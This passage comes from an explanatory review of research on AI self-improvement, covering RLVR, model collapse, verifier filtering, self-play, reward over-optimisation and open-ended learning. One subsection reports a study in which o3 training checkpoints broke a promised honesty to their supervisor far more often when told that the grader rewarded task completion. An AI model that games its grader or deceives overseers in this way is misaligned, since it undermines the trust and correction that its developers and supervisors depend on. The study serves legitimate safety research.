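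If an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes (25%) and nine of twelve failures (75%), GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among the failures. Training the model to imitate the successes instead reinforces the shortcut, because one of them contains it.

Each level had 16 test problems, so the base model failed all 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest levels. Its average success rate there was very probably below 0.02%, so the change from training was much larger than in the AIME experiments. The main caveat is that the difficulty comes from the length limit. With more room, the base model might have solved some of these problems using ordinary steps. The training taught it a shorter procedure, which is valuable but different from discovering rules it didn't know.

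The result also held in a pretrained language model. After training to simplify logical circuits, Qwen3-4B could find compressed solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely found within 1,024 before training. It also applied the shortcuts to new variables and to a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that can search for information may solve tasks that it could not solve without searching, however many answers it sampled. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it may first have to look up who the director is. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it with the ordinary pass@k formula, applied separately for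 each T.

The experiment used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions. Neither copy was trained on mathematics. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds each.

| Task | Base | Supervised | RL | Gained by RL over base | Lost by RL |
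|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged the agent's capability boundary, specifically on tasks with dependent searches. Only six problems changed on those tasks, five gains and one loss, which is too few to support this conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 1% would also have a 25% chance of appearing as a gain, because all 64 of the base model's attempts failed and at least one of the trained model's succeeded. The split was the same for independent searches, so the table gives no evidence that the effect is specific to dependent ones. Pooling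 the two search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but Zhai and colleagues did not make their claim about the two tasks together.

The comparison with supervised training is stronger. Only one of the two agents solved each of ten dependent-search problems, and in nine cases it was the RL agent. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning was the better training method here, but not that it gave the agent abilities the base model lacked. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the learning signal, since both agents trained on the same questions. However, the supervised agent imitated search records that they had constructed from annotations, and better examples might have narrowed the gap.

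In their own analysis, the mechanism is closer to reweighting. The RL agent mostly used search strategies that the base model already had, but it more often chose the ones that led to correct answers, and it made better use of what it found.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Yuan and colleagues argue that RLVR seems only to rerank existing answers when the base model already has a high pass@k. Because the base model can already solve most of these problems within k attempts, training can add few solved problems but lose many. Studies that find new abilities usually start with tasks the base model almost never completes, even though it can perform the necessary steps. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) treats having these skills as a requirement for gaining new abilities. In its experiments, reinforcement learning combined skills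 when supervised training had taught them first, and otherwise mainly amplified existing behaviour.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the kind of skill. Qu cites a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already plan. Weak planning still limited their performance on less familiar problems.

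Longer training helps only under some conditions. The valid shortcuts in the letter task appeared thousands of iterations into training, so a short run would have missed them. But when Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 300 steps, its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, then fell to 66.7%. The letter task included easy problems that provided early rewards and harder ones on which a new procedure earned rewards. If a training set contains only problems that existing strategies can solve, more training may just make the model rely on fewer strategies.

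The sampling budget also affects the conclusion. On the hard graph-colouring task, a study could correctly report a large gain with one attempt and no gain with 2,048. For a self-improvement loop, the relevant budget is the number of candidates it can generate and check. If checking a candidate means training another model, raising the success rate from one in 2,000 to one in two could determine whether the loop works.

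### What small models show about frontier training

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and only a few went above 30 billion. The constraint should also hold for larger models, because RLVR has no success to reinforce when every sample fails. But the measured losses and crossover points may differ, because a stronger base model finds rare solutions more often, and companies can train for longer, on more varied tasks and with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment could overcome the limits they found.

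Within the range of sizes tested, there is a little evidence that larger models have a smaller net loss. The two 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues examined each still solved about 99% of the questions their starting models had solved. One gained 8 questions and the other gained 16, while each lost 23. Both net losses were much smaller than ProRL-1.5B-v2's, but the models also differed in their training recipes and starting points, so size may not be the reason. Outsiders usually can't run the same comparison on leading commercial systems, because companies rarely release the base models behind them.

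The starting models in these studies had also sometimes benefited from earlier reinforcement learning. ProRL began with a small model that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RLVR. Comparing the final model with that starting point measures what one more round of training adds, with anything inherited from the earlier round counted as an existing ability. Over several rounds, a self-improvement loop could produce a model well beyond the first base model even if each round mostly made rare successes reliable, provided that those successes became parts of harder solutions in the next round.

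## Training on a model's own outputs and judgements

When self-training runs for many rounds, each model learns partly from text that earlier models wrote, and a model often judges which text to keep. The generated text can lose rare cases that the original data contained. The judge can also make more mistakes as the text becomes less like the examples it learned to assess.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data with its output. The models first lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. Later, they converge on a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much lower variance.

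The simplest example is a bell curve refitted to its own samples. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from that one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations, the expected variance is

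σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this version. The variance still tends to zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the expected variance constant. In a typical run with n = 100, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the starting point grows by σ²/n per generation.

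Rare items disappear first. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For 100 generations, the bound is only 9.5% for a word that occurred ten times, but more than 99.99% for one that occurred a thousand times. They conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large and the fit is close to optimal. This is less reassuring for a self-improvement loop, because its most valuable outputs may be very rare.

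Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations, fine-tuned on generated text, did worse on real text, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which may have reduced variety faster than ordinary sampling would.

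### Keeping the original data

In these examples, new data replace the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to all the earlier data. The experiments trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. With replacement, the error on real stories rose from one generation to the next. With accumulation, it stayed the same or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, but models trained on an equally large set of purely generated text still got worse.

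The theory uses linear regression. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same expected squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise has a weight of 1/i and its contribution to the squared error has a weight of 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

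A model can stay within a limit on average error and still lose some rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, the chance that a model's coverage of a chosen rare group falls below a set fraction of that group's original share.

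### Filtering with an outside check

A model trained on generated data can outperform the model that produced the data if an outside check selects which examples to use. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports an experiment in which models were trained on an earlier model's answers to an arithmetic task. Training on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the earlier model's training set, produced a model worse than the earlier one. Selecting answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the earlier one when selection quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, so even a fairly poor check was useful.

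However, a biased check limits the improvement. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a regression model that repeatedly generates data, discards what a judge rejects (the paper's "verifier", which can be wrong), and refits itself. They prove that the model converges on the judge's best estimate. If that estimate is 0.2 away from the truth, a model that starts 0.5 away will improve until it is 0.2 away, while one that starts 0.1 away will eventually get worse. A stricter judge changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges on.

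In an experiment with images, a network was trained on only 500 handwritten digits, then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. By the end, its digits looked comparable to those of a network trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. The first network did improve, but the filter supplied information that the 500 images did not contain.

### Zenil's argument against closed self-training

In 2026, the computer scientist Hector Zenil argued that self-training cannot lead to an intelligence explosion. The argument treats a model as a distribution Qₜ that should match the real distribution P. In each round, the model trains on a mixture with a share αₜ of outside data. If it fits the mixture perfectly, then

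Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each round multiplies the model's distance from P by 1 − αₜ. If αₜ is zero, nothing pulls the model towards P, and sampling errors push it away, as with the refitted bell curve. Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else. Samples from Qₜ therefore contain no information about P that Qₜ lacks. Since a fully autonomous system would have to rely increasingly on its own output, αₜ would tend to zero and the system would degenerate.

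The last step is too strong, and a later version of the paper corrects it. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept that outside data can still provide unlimited correction in total even if its share shrinks towards zero. Suppose the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After 99 rounds, the remaining distance is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…(99/100), or 1% of the original, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the remaining distance never falls below half the original, because the sum of these shares is finite, whereas the sum in the first case is infinite.

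This calculation leaves out the new errors that each round adds. If those errors stay the same size, a shrinking share of outside data eventually becomes too small to correct them, so they must shrink too, as they do when data accumulate. *Position* (2025) explains that accumulation drives the share of real data towards zero, yet the error probably does not diverge. In some cases, avoiding divergence also requires the amount of generated data to grow no faster than linearly. A vanishing share of outside data is therefore not enough to cause collapse, but a model that avoids collapse does not necessarily improve.

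Zenil and colleagues also limit their argument to loops without a reliable outside check, such as a proof checker, an experiment or measured performance, and they acknowledge that their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They describe current systems such as Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical language models.

The data-processing inequality also does not rule out gains from further computation on information a model already has. The number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes computation, and a model that has done it can learn the result. The earlier version of the argument also relied on falling entropy as proof that intelligence could not grow, but RLVR often makes answers more accurate while making them less varied. The argument is convincing for a model that only imitates itself, but few serious proposals for self-improvement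 work that way.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can improve without outside answers if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap,

gap = J(filtered answers) − J(all answers),

where J is average quality and the model's own scores do the filtering. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 24 wrong, so accuracy among those it keeps is 57%. The gap is 17 percentage points, and training on the accepted answers can pass most of that gain to the next model.

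Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two mathematics tests. Almost no verification method gave the smallest models, or Llama-2 7B, a positive gap, although these models solved some of the problems. With the most reliable method, in which the model reasons before scoring, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gap was wider with a better judge and narrower with a better generator. Most models gained nothing on factual questions, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

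When the models repeated the process, the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, at the same rate regardless of model size, and the answers became less varied. The theory of Yi and colleagues would suggest this result. Once a model mostly produces answers it would accept, filtering them again changes little, so more rounds can't help unless the judge improves too.

### Sharpening

Majority voting is a simple way for a model to judge its own answers. In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at Google had a 540-billion-parameter model answer each training question many times, then trained it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer, without using any correct answers from people. Its score on GSM8K, the test of school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

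Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a theory of such gains in 2024. They call the process sharpening because training concentrates a model's probability on the responses it already rates most highly. If the correct answer to a question has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, the most common answer among many samples will almost always be the correct one. Training the model on that answer can raise its single-attempt accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. But if the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, the same procedure lowers accuracy towards zero.

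Sharpening therefore helps when a model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. In their analysis, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of its own best response, so finding rare answers takes many samples even when the model judges its own outputs. Once the most common answer has nearly all the probability, further sharpening changes almost nothing.

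### Extending a skill one step at a time

Self-training can go further if the model moves to slightly harder problems in each round. Nayoung Lee and colleagues showed this in 2025 with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A model that had learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits generated its own answers to slightly longer problems and trained on them. By repeating this, it learned to add 100-digit numbers, with no apparent sign of levelling off.

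*Recursive Improvement* (Kellogg, 2025) gives a short version of this kind of recipe. A model generates questions and answers, a majority vote removes the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest before starting again. Each round involves only a small distribution shift. A model trained on problems with up to 10 digits may fail on almost all 100-digit problems but get most 11-digit ones right. After it trains on 11-digit problems, 12-digit problems are only slightly outside its training distribution.

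Mistakes in one round can become training data for the next. A model that advances one digit per round needs 90 rounds to get from 10 digits to 100, and errors can compound over those rounds as they do over a long chain of steps. For harder tasks such as multiplication, Lee and colleagues filtered out suspiciously short answers and answers on which several separately trained models disagreed.

This is strong evidence that self-training can take a model far outside its original training distribution. But the task was unusually convenient, because the researchers knew which problems were slightly harder and the same procedure works at every length. A model looking for a better training algorithm has no such sequence of slightly harder problems to follow, and the next step may require a different method.

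### Self-play on invented problems

In self-play for reasoning, the model also invents the problems. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, uses one model both to propose small programming tasks and to solve them, with a code interpreter to check the answers. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, which favours hard but solvable tasks. After training without human-written problems, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests. These models were already pretrained, so the "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the further training.

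R-Zero, also from 2025, removes the interpreter. A challenger model writes mathematics questions, and a solver's majority vote supplies the answers. If a share p of the solver's answers agree with the majority, the challenger's main reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

which is highest when half of them agree. Such questions give the solver the most to learn from, but they are also ones on which the vote is unreliable. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 6.5 points. Over three rounds, however, the accuracy of the voted answers fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was learning from more and more mistakes as the questions became harder.

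Later systems have extended self-play to agents that use tools, to proving theorems, and to inventing very hard mathematics problems. According to the survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues, self-play works very well where a program can check the results. One study in the survey finds that stability depends on two separate controls, one on which data enter training and one on what ties the reward to reality. When either fails, training normally collapses. Another study finds that the proposer, which generates the problems, settles on a narrow range that earns the reward, leaving the solver little new to learn. Running code in an interpreter can prevent false answers, but it doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. Research on evolving task sets tries to address this limitation.

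### A judge facing mostly bad proposals

Even an accurate judge can fill a loop with false improvements if real ones are rare. Suppose 1% of proposals are real improvements, and a judge accepts 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Of 1,000 proposals, 10 are real and the judge accepts 9.5 of them on average. It also accepts 2% of the other 990, or 19.8. Only 9.5 of the 29.3 accepted proposals, about a third, are real. In general,

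precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of real improvements among proposals, s is the share of those that the judge accepts, and f is the share of the others that it accepts.

If a real improvement gains one unit and a false one loses half a unit, the loop gains 9.5 units and loses 9.9, a net loss of 0.4. Precision also tends to fall as a loop succeeds, because the loop uses up the easy improvements. If only one proposal in a thousand is a real improvement, precision drops to 4.5%. Distribution shift can also lower precision by raising f, the false acceptance rate. If unfamiliar proposals raise f from 2% to 10% while b is still 1%, precision falls to about 9%.

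If two checks made independent errors, requiring both to accept a proposal would raise precision from 32% to 96% in the original example. But asking the same model twice may add almost nothing, because it is likely to repeat its mistake. Song and colleagues found that different verification methods accepted substantially different answers, and that combining them could help.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

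A judge's average error rate also understates the risk when a system searches for outputs that score well. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this with reward models, which learn to predict how much people will like an output. One large reward model stood in for human preference, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimised outputs against a small model and scored them with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

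They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones. When the system picks the best of n samples, the true score follows roughly

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10 and 2.4 for n = 1,000. If the true score peaked at ten samples, picking the best of a thousand would cancel the whole gain.

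This is an OOD failure of the reward model, which learned from outputs similar to the original ones. Optimisation moves towards outputs that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Random errors alone would only weaken the gains. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance in true quality, on average 80% of a high score's excess over the mean reflects true quality. If it is four times as large, 20% does. The true score falls only if the overrating grows faster than the score, which can happen where the reward model has no data to correct it. New human judgements of the optimised outputs would supply such data, but a self-improvement loop would need them repeatedly as its outputs changed.

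### Training that favours the grader

A capable model may also learn to predict its grader and aim for the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. So the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents that gave different copies opposite beliefs about the grader.

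In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and others described the reverse. The models came from earlier and later stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

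| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, % | Grader rewards honesty, % | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Later | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Repeated mentions of honesty might make any model more honest, but both sets of documents discussed it, and the difference between them still grew nearly fivefold. Across 14 coding tests, the model at later stages also sided more with the grader when the programming style the grader supposedly preferred conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Its behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The size of the trend varied between tests. The run also left out the safety training that released models receive, so the rates don't describe those models.

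More training examples may not remove the problem, which is a case of underspecification. A model that has learned to do the task and one that has learned to get the grader's approval will behave differently only when the grader is absent or mistaken. In a self-improvement loop, the grader is most likely to be mistaken about new kinds of proposal, so the second model can most easily gain approval for these without improving anything.

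### Which evaluators support lasting gains

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability and observe that the gains from self-improvement follow the same order.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies only to formally stated tasks |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can still pass |
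| Learned judge | Reward models, prompted language models | Limited by its own ability, and open to manipulation |
| Self-assessment | Confidence, agreement among a model's own answers | Shares the generator's mistakes |

Proof checkers allow a system to train on its own proofs indefinitely without accepting a false one. By contrast, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews studies in which models stopped improving after a few rounds of criticising their own text, and revision without outside feedback sometimes made their reasoning worse. Self-assessment is especially risky as a training reward. One study that Chen and colleagues discuss found that rewards tied to a model's confidence gave too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforced them.

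Chen and colleagues call the ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tasks with strong verifiers, such as mathematics and programming, also have plenty of training data and clear measures of progress, so gains there may be easier to achieve and to demonstrate. Experiments that change only the evaluator give better evidence of its effect. *Beyond Model Collapse* reports such an experiment in arithmetic, where accuracy rose with the quality of the evaluator.

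The Mirror Loop study, which the survey also describes, had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round made the revisions informative again. A revision can add new information without improving the answer, so this result supports the ranking less directly.

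A strong evaluator doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In one series of reinforcement-learning runs on programming, the reward came from actually checking the code, yet the success rate on single attempts rose and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent this. Designers therefore also have to keep training stable, for example by testing each new model on old tasks and returning to an earlier version if it has got worse.

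The most reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks. Some researchers are trying to extend reliable checking to more tasks by training the judge in a loop of its own. That could help if proofs, experiments or people correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge learns only from its own verdicts, it has the same problem as a model that trains on its own unchecked answers.

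## Theories of open-ended learning

Open-ended learning keeps producing new and learnable tasks or artefacts, with no fixed final goal. Some of its methods were first developed because even a reliable evaluator can mislead a search when the steps that lead to a solution score badly. Some researchers now see open-ended learning as the way for AI systems to keep improving indefinitely.

### Deception and novelty search

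A score is deceptive when following it leads a search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like the direct way out but doesn't work, and escaping requires pushing them together first. Intermediate steps like this are called stepping stones. A search that keeps only the best-scoring candidates discards any stepping stone with a low score, even if the scores are accurate.

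Designers can sometimes avoid deception by rewarding a series of easier goals, but then they have to know the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search instead ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours,

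ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. The most novel candidates produce the next generation through random changes, and any candidate above a set threshold also enters the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground. The algorithm checks candidates against the goal only to know when to stop.

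In the main experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Goal-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished. In a maze with dead ends that led towards the goal, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, goal-based search in 3, and random selection in 4. In an easier maze, both searches always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and goal-based search needed 56,334.

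The walls of the maze contributed to this success. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could score as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search based on distance did no better, solving it in 2.

The descriptor mattered too, although it could be crude. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and recording only the final square made the search about three times slower but still worked. When the descriptor was the distance to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because two places far apart counted as the same behaviour if they were equally far from the goal.

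Searching for novelty may also affect what later generations can do. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) compared selection methods on a maze, a simulated robot arm and a toy problem. It found that evolvability, roughly the variety of outcomes that mutations can reach, was higher under novelty search than under selection for performance or random selection. The title calls this inevitable, which three simple tasks can't establish. But a self-improvement loop that selects only for the current score may well discard candidates whose successors would have been more varied.

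### Archives of stepping stones

Novelty search does not select good solutions over bad ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for solutions that are both varied and high-scoring. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features, for example the fastest robot that is tall and light. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random occupied cell, makes a changed copy of its candidate, and measures the copy's features and score. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

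A slow, tall robot can therefore survive as long as no other tall robot of the same weight is faster. Its descendants may later take over a very different cell, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching. They cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions than a separate search for each cell did. Mouret and Clune's own results were preliminary, and they planned to repeat all the experiments. The method also needs a few well-chosen features rather than many, because with ten divisions per feature, three features make 1,000 cells and ten make 10 billion.

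Go-Explore keeps a similar archive of places an agent has reached. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two reasons why reinforcement learning explores badly when rewards are sparse. An agent may lose track of promising places, or it may fail to get back to them because it keeps trying random actions on the way. If each action has a 5% chance of being random and any random action ruins the attempt, the agent will complete a 100-action path back only about 0.6% of the time.

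Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells and stores the best route it has found to each one. It returns to a stored cell without exploring on the way, then tries random actions from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, it scored 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for the average human player. When the researchers defined cells by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys, the score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

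Both results relied on a simulator that could save and restore the exact state of the game. During exploration, the program could reload a distant room instead of making the agent walk back to it. Ecoffet and colleagues then trained a network on the best routes and tested it in games with random disturbances, so the final player did not need to restore saved states. They also describe a version that learns to return to earlier states by playing instead of reloading. The main version, which reloads, suits a self-improvement loop well because old code and model weights can be restored exactly, but a laboratory experiment that has used up its sample can't be reloaded.

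### Tasks that grow with the learner

In a fixed maze, novelty runs out once robots have reached every part of it. POET, a 2019 system, changes the environments as well as the agents. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how POET pairs each agent with its own terrain, makes small random changes to the terrains, keeps challenging ones on which agents perform differently, and occasionally moves agents between terrains. Some agents eventually solved terrains that could not be solved by training on them directly, so skills learned on one terrain had helped agents solve another.

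POET produced a varied set of specialist agents. AdA, a 2023 agent from Google DeepMind, was more general. It trained in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks that differ in layout and game rules. Training prioritised the tasks from which the agent could learn most. As training went on, AdA solved more held-out tasks, some at the first attempt and others after a few.

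The ability to work out an unfamiliar game therefore transferred, at least to new games in the same kind of world. This transfer is closer to recombination than to extrapolation beyond the support of the training distribution, and it gives no evidence of transfer to programming or science. Gains in new abilities also began to level off after about a month of training. A larger agent and more tasks both improved generalisation, so Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limits of the network and the task space. They expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can solve every terrain its settings allow.

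### When is a system open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The products, or artefacts, may be designs, theorems or successive versions of an agent. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

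- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that whenever an observer stops learning, there will always be a later artefact that is harder for them to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

A television showing steady random noise fails the first condition. If each dot on the screen takes one of 256 shades with equal probability, an observer can learn these probabilities, but even the best prediction leaves 8 bits of uncertainty per dot. At any stage, all future frames are equally surprising to the observer. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, the observer may be surprised again and again. But having watched the earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next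 one, so the second condition fails.

A finite set of tasks can be learnable, but it can't stay novel. If the observer's error depends only on which task appears, one task must have the largest error for an observer who stopped learning at time t. Once that task has appeared, no later task can exceed its error, which violates the novelty condition. By similar reasoning, Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a fixed data set is not open-ended for an observer able to model that data. They allow that such a model might still combine ideas in an open-ended way if it has an outside check on which combinations are valid.

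The novelty condition requires errors to keep growing, but the growth may become negligible. Errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last, satisfy it even though they never reach 2. Nobody can establish from a finite record that novelty will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues also speak of systems that are open-ended up to a time horizon, which for AdA was about a month.

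Other researchers use the term "open-ended" more loosely. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply it to a system in which one agent rewrites both itself and a second agent, which designs optimisation algorithms. In their main experiments, the system ran for 100 rounds and scored its designs on fixed sets of benchmark problems. Under Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, this would count as bounded self-refinement, because the evaluator never changed.

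### Does superhuman intelligence require open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be capable of open-ended invention, because people gain knowledge that way and the system has to surpass them. They accept that some body of data could in principle produce such a system, but they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because people seldom record in full how an idea developed and a system that makes discoveries has to keep adapting to what it has already found. They recommend something like the scientific method, in which a model proposes hypotheses, tests them against evidence and learns from the results.

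One of the paper's own examples counts against the strict claim that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. The example is an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and so would never find a Go program's play novel. Such an oracle would be superhuman at Go but would have no better strategies left to discover. The same could be true of a system that outperformed people on a very long but finite list of tasks. The claim follows only if the list includes making discoveries without end, and in that case the definition of superhuman intelligence already assumes most of the conclusion.

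The learnability condition causes a further difficulty. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, who found its moves surprising and improved by studying them. For an average player, they say, such a program stops being learnable once its style becomes too unusual to imitate. Likewise, a superhuman system whose discoveries nobody could follow would no longer be open-ended for people, even though it might be more capable than before. Hughes and colleagues sensibly regard this as a reason to build systems that can explain their discoveries, but it also means that a system can be superhuman without being open-ended for human observers.

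It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a system needs a way to obtain evidence missing from its past data if it is to go well beyond what people know. Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that training larger models on passively collected data would soon reach a plateau. Progress since then isn't a direct test of this prediction, because leading models are now also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

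### Which novelty matters?

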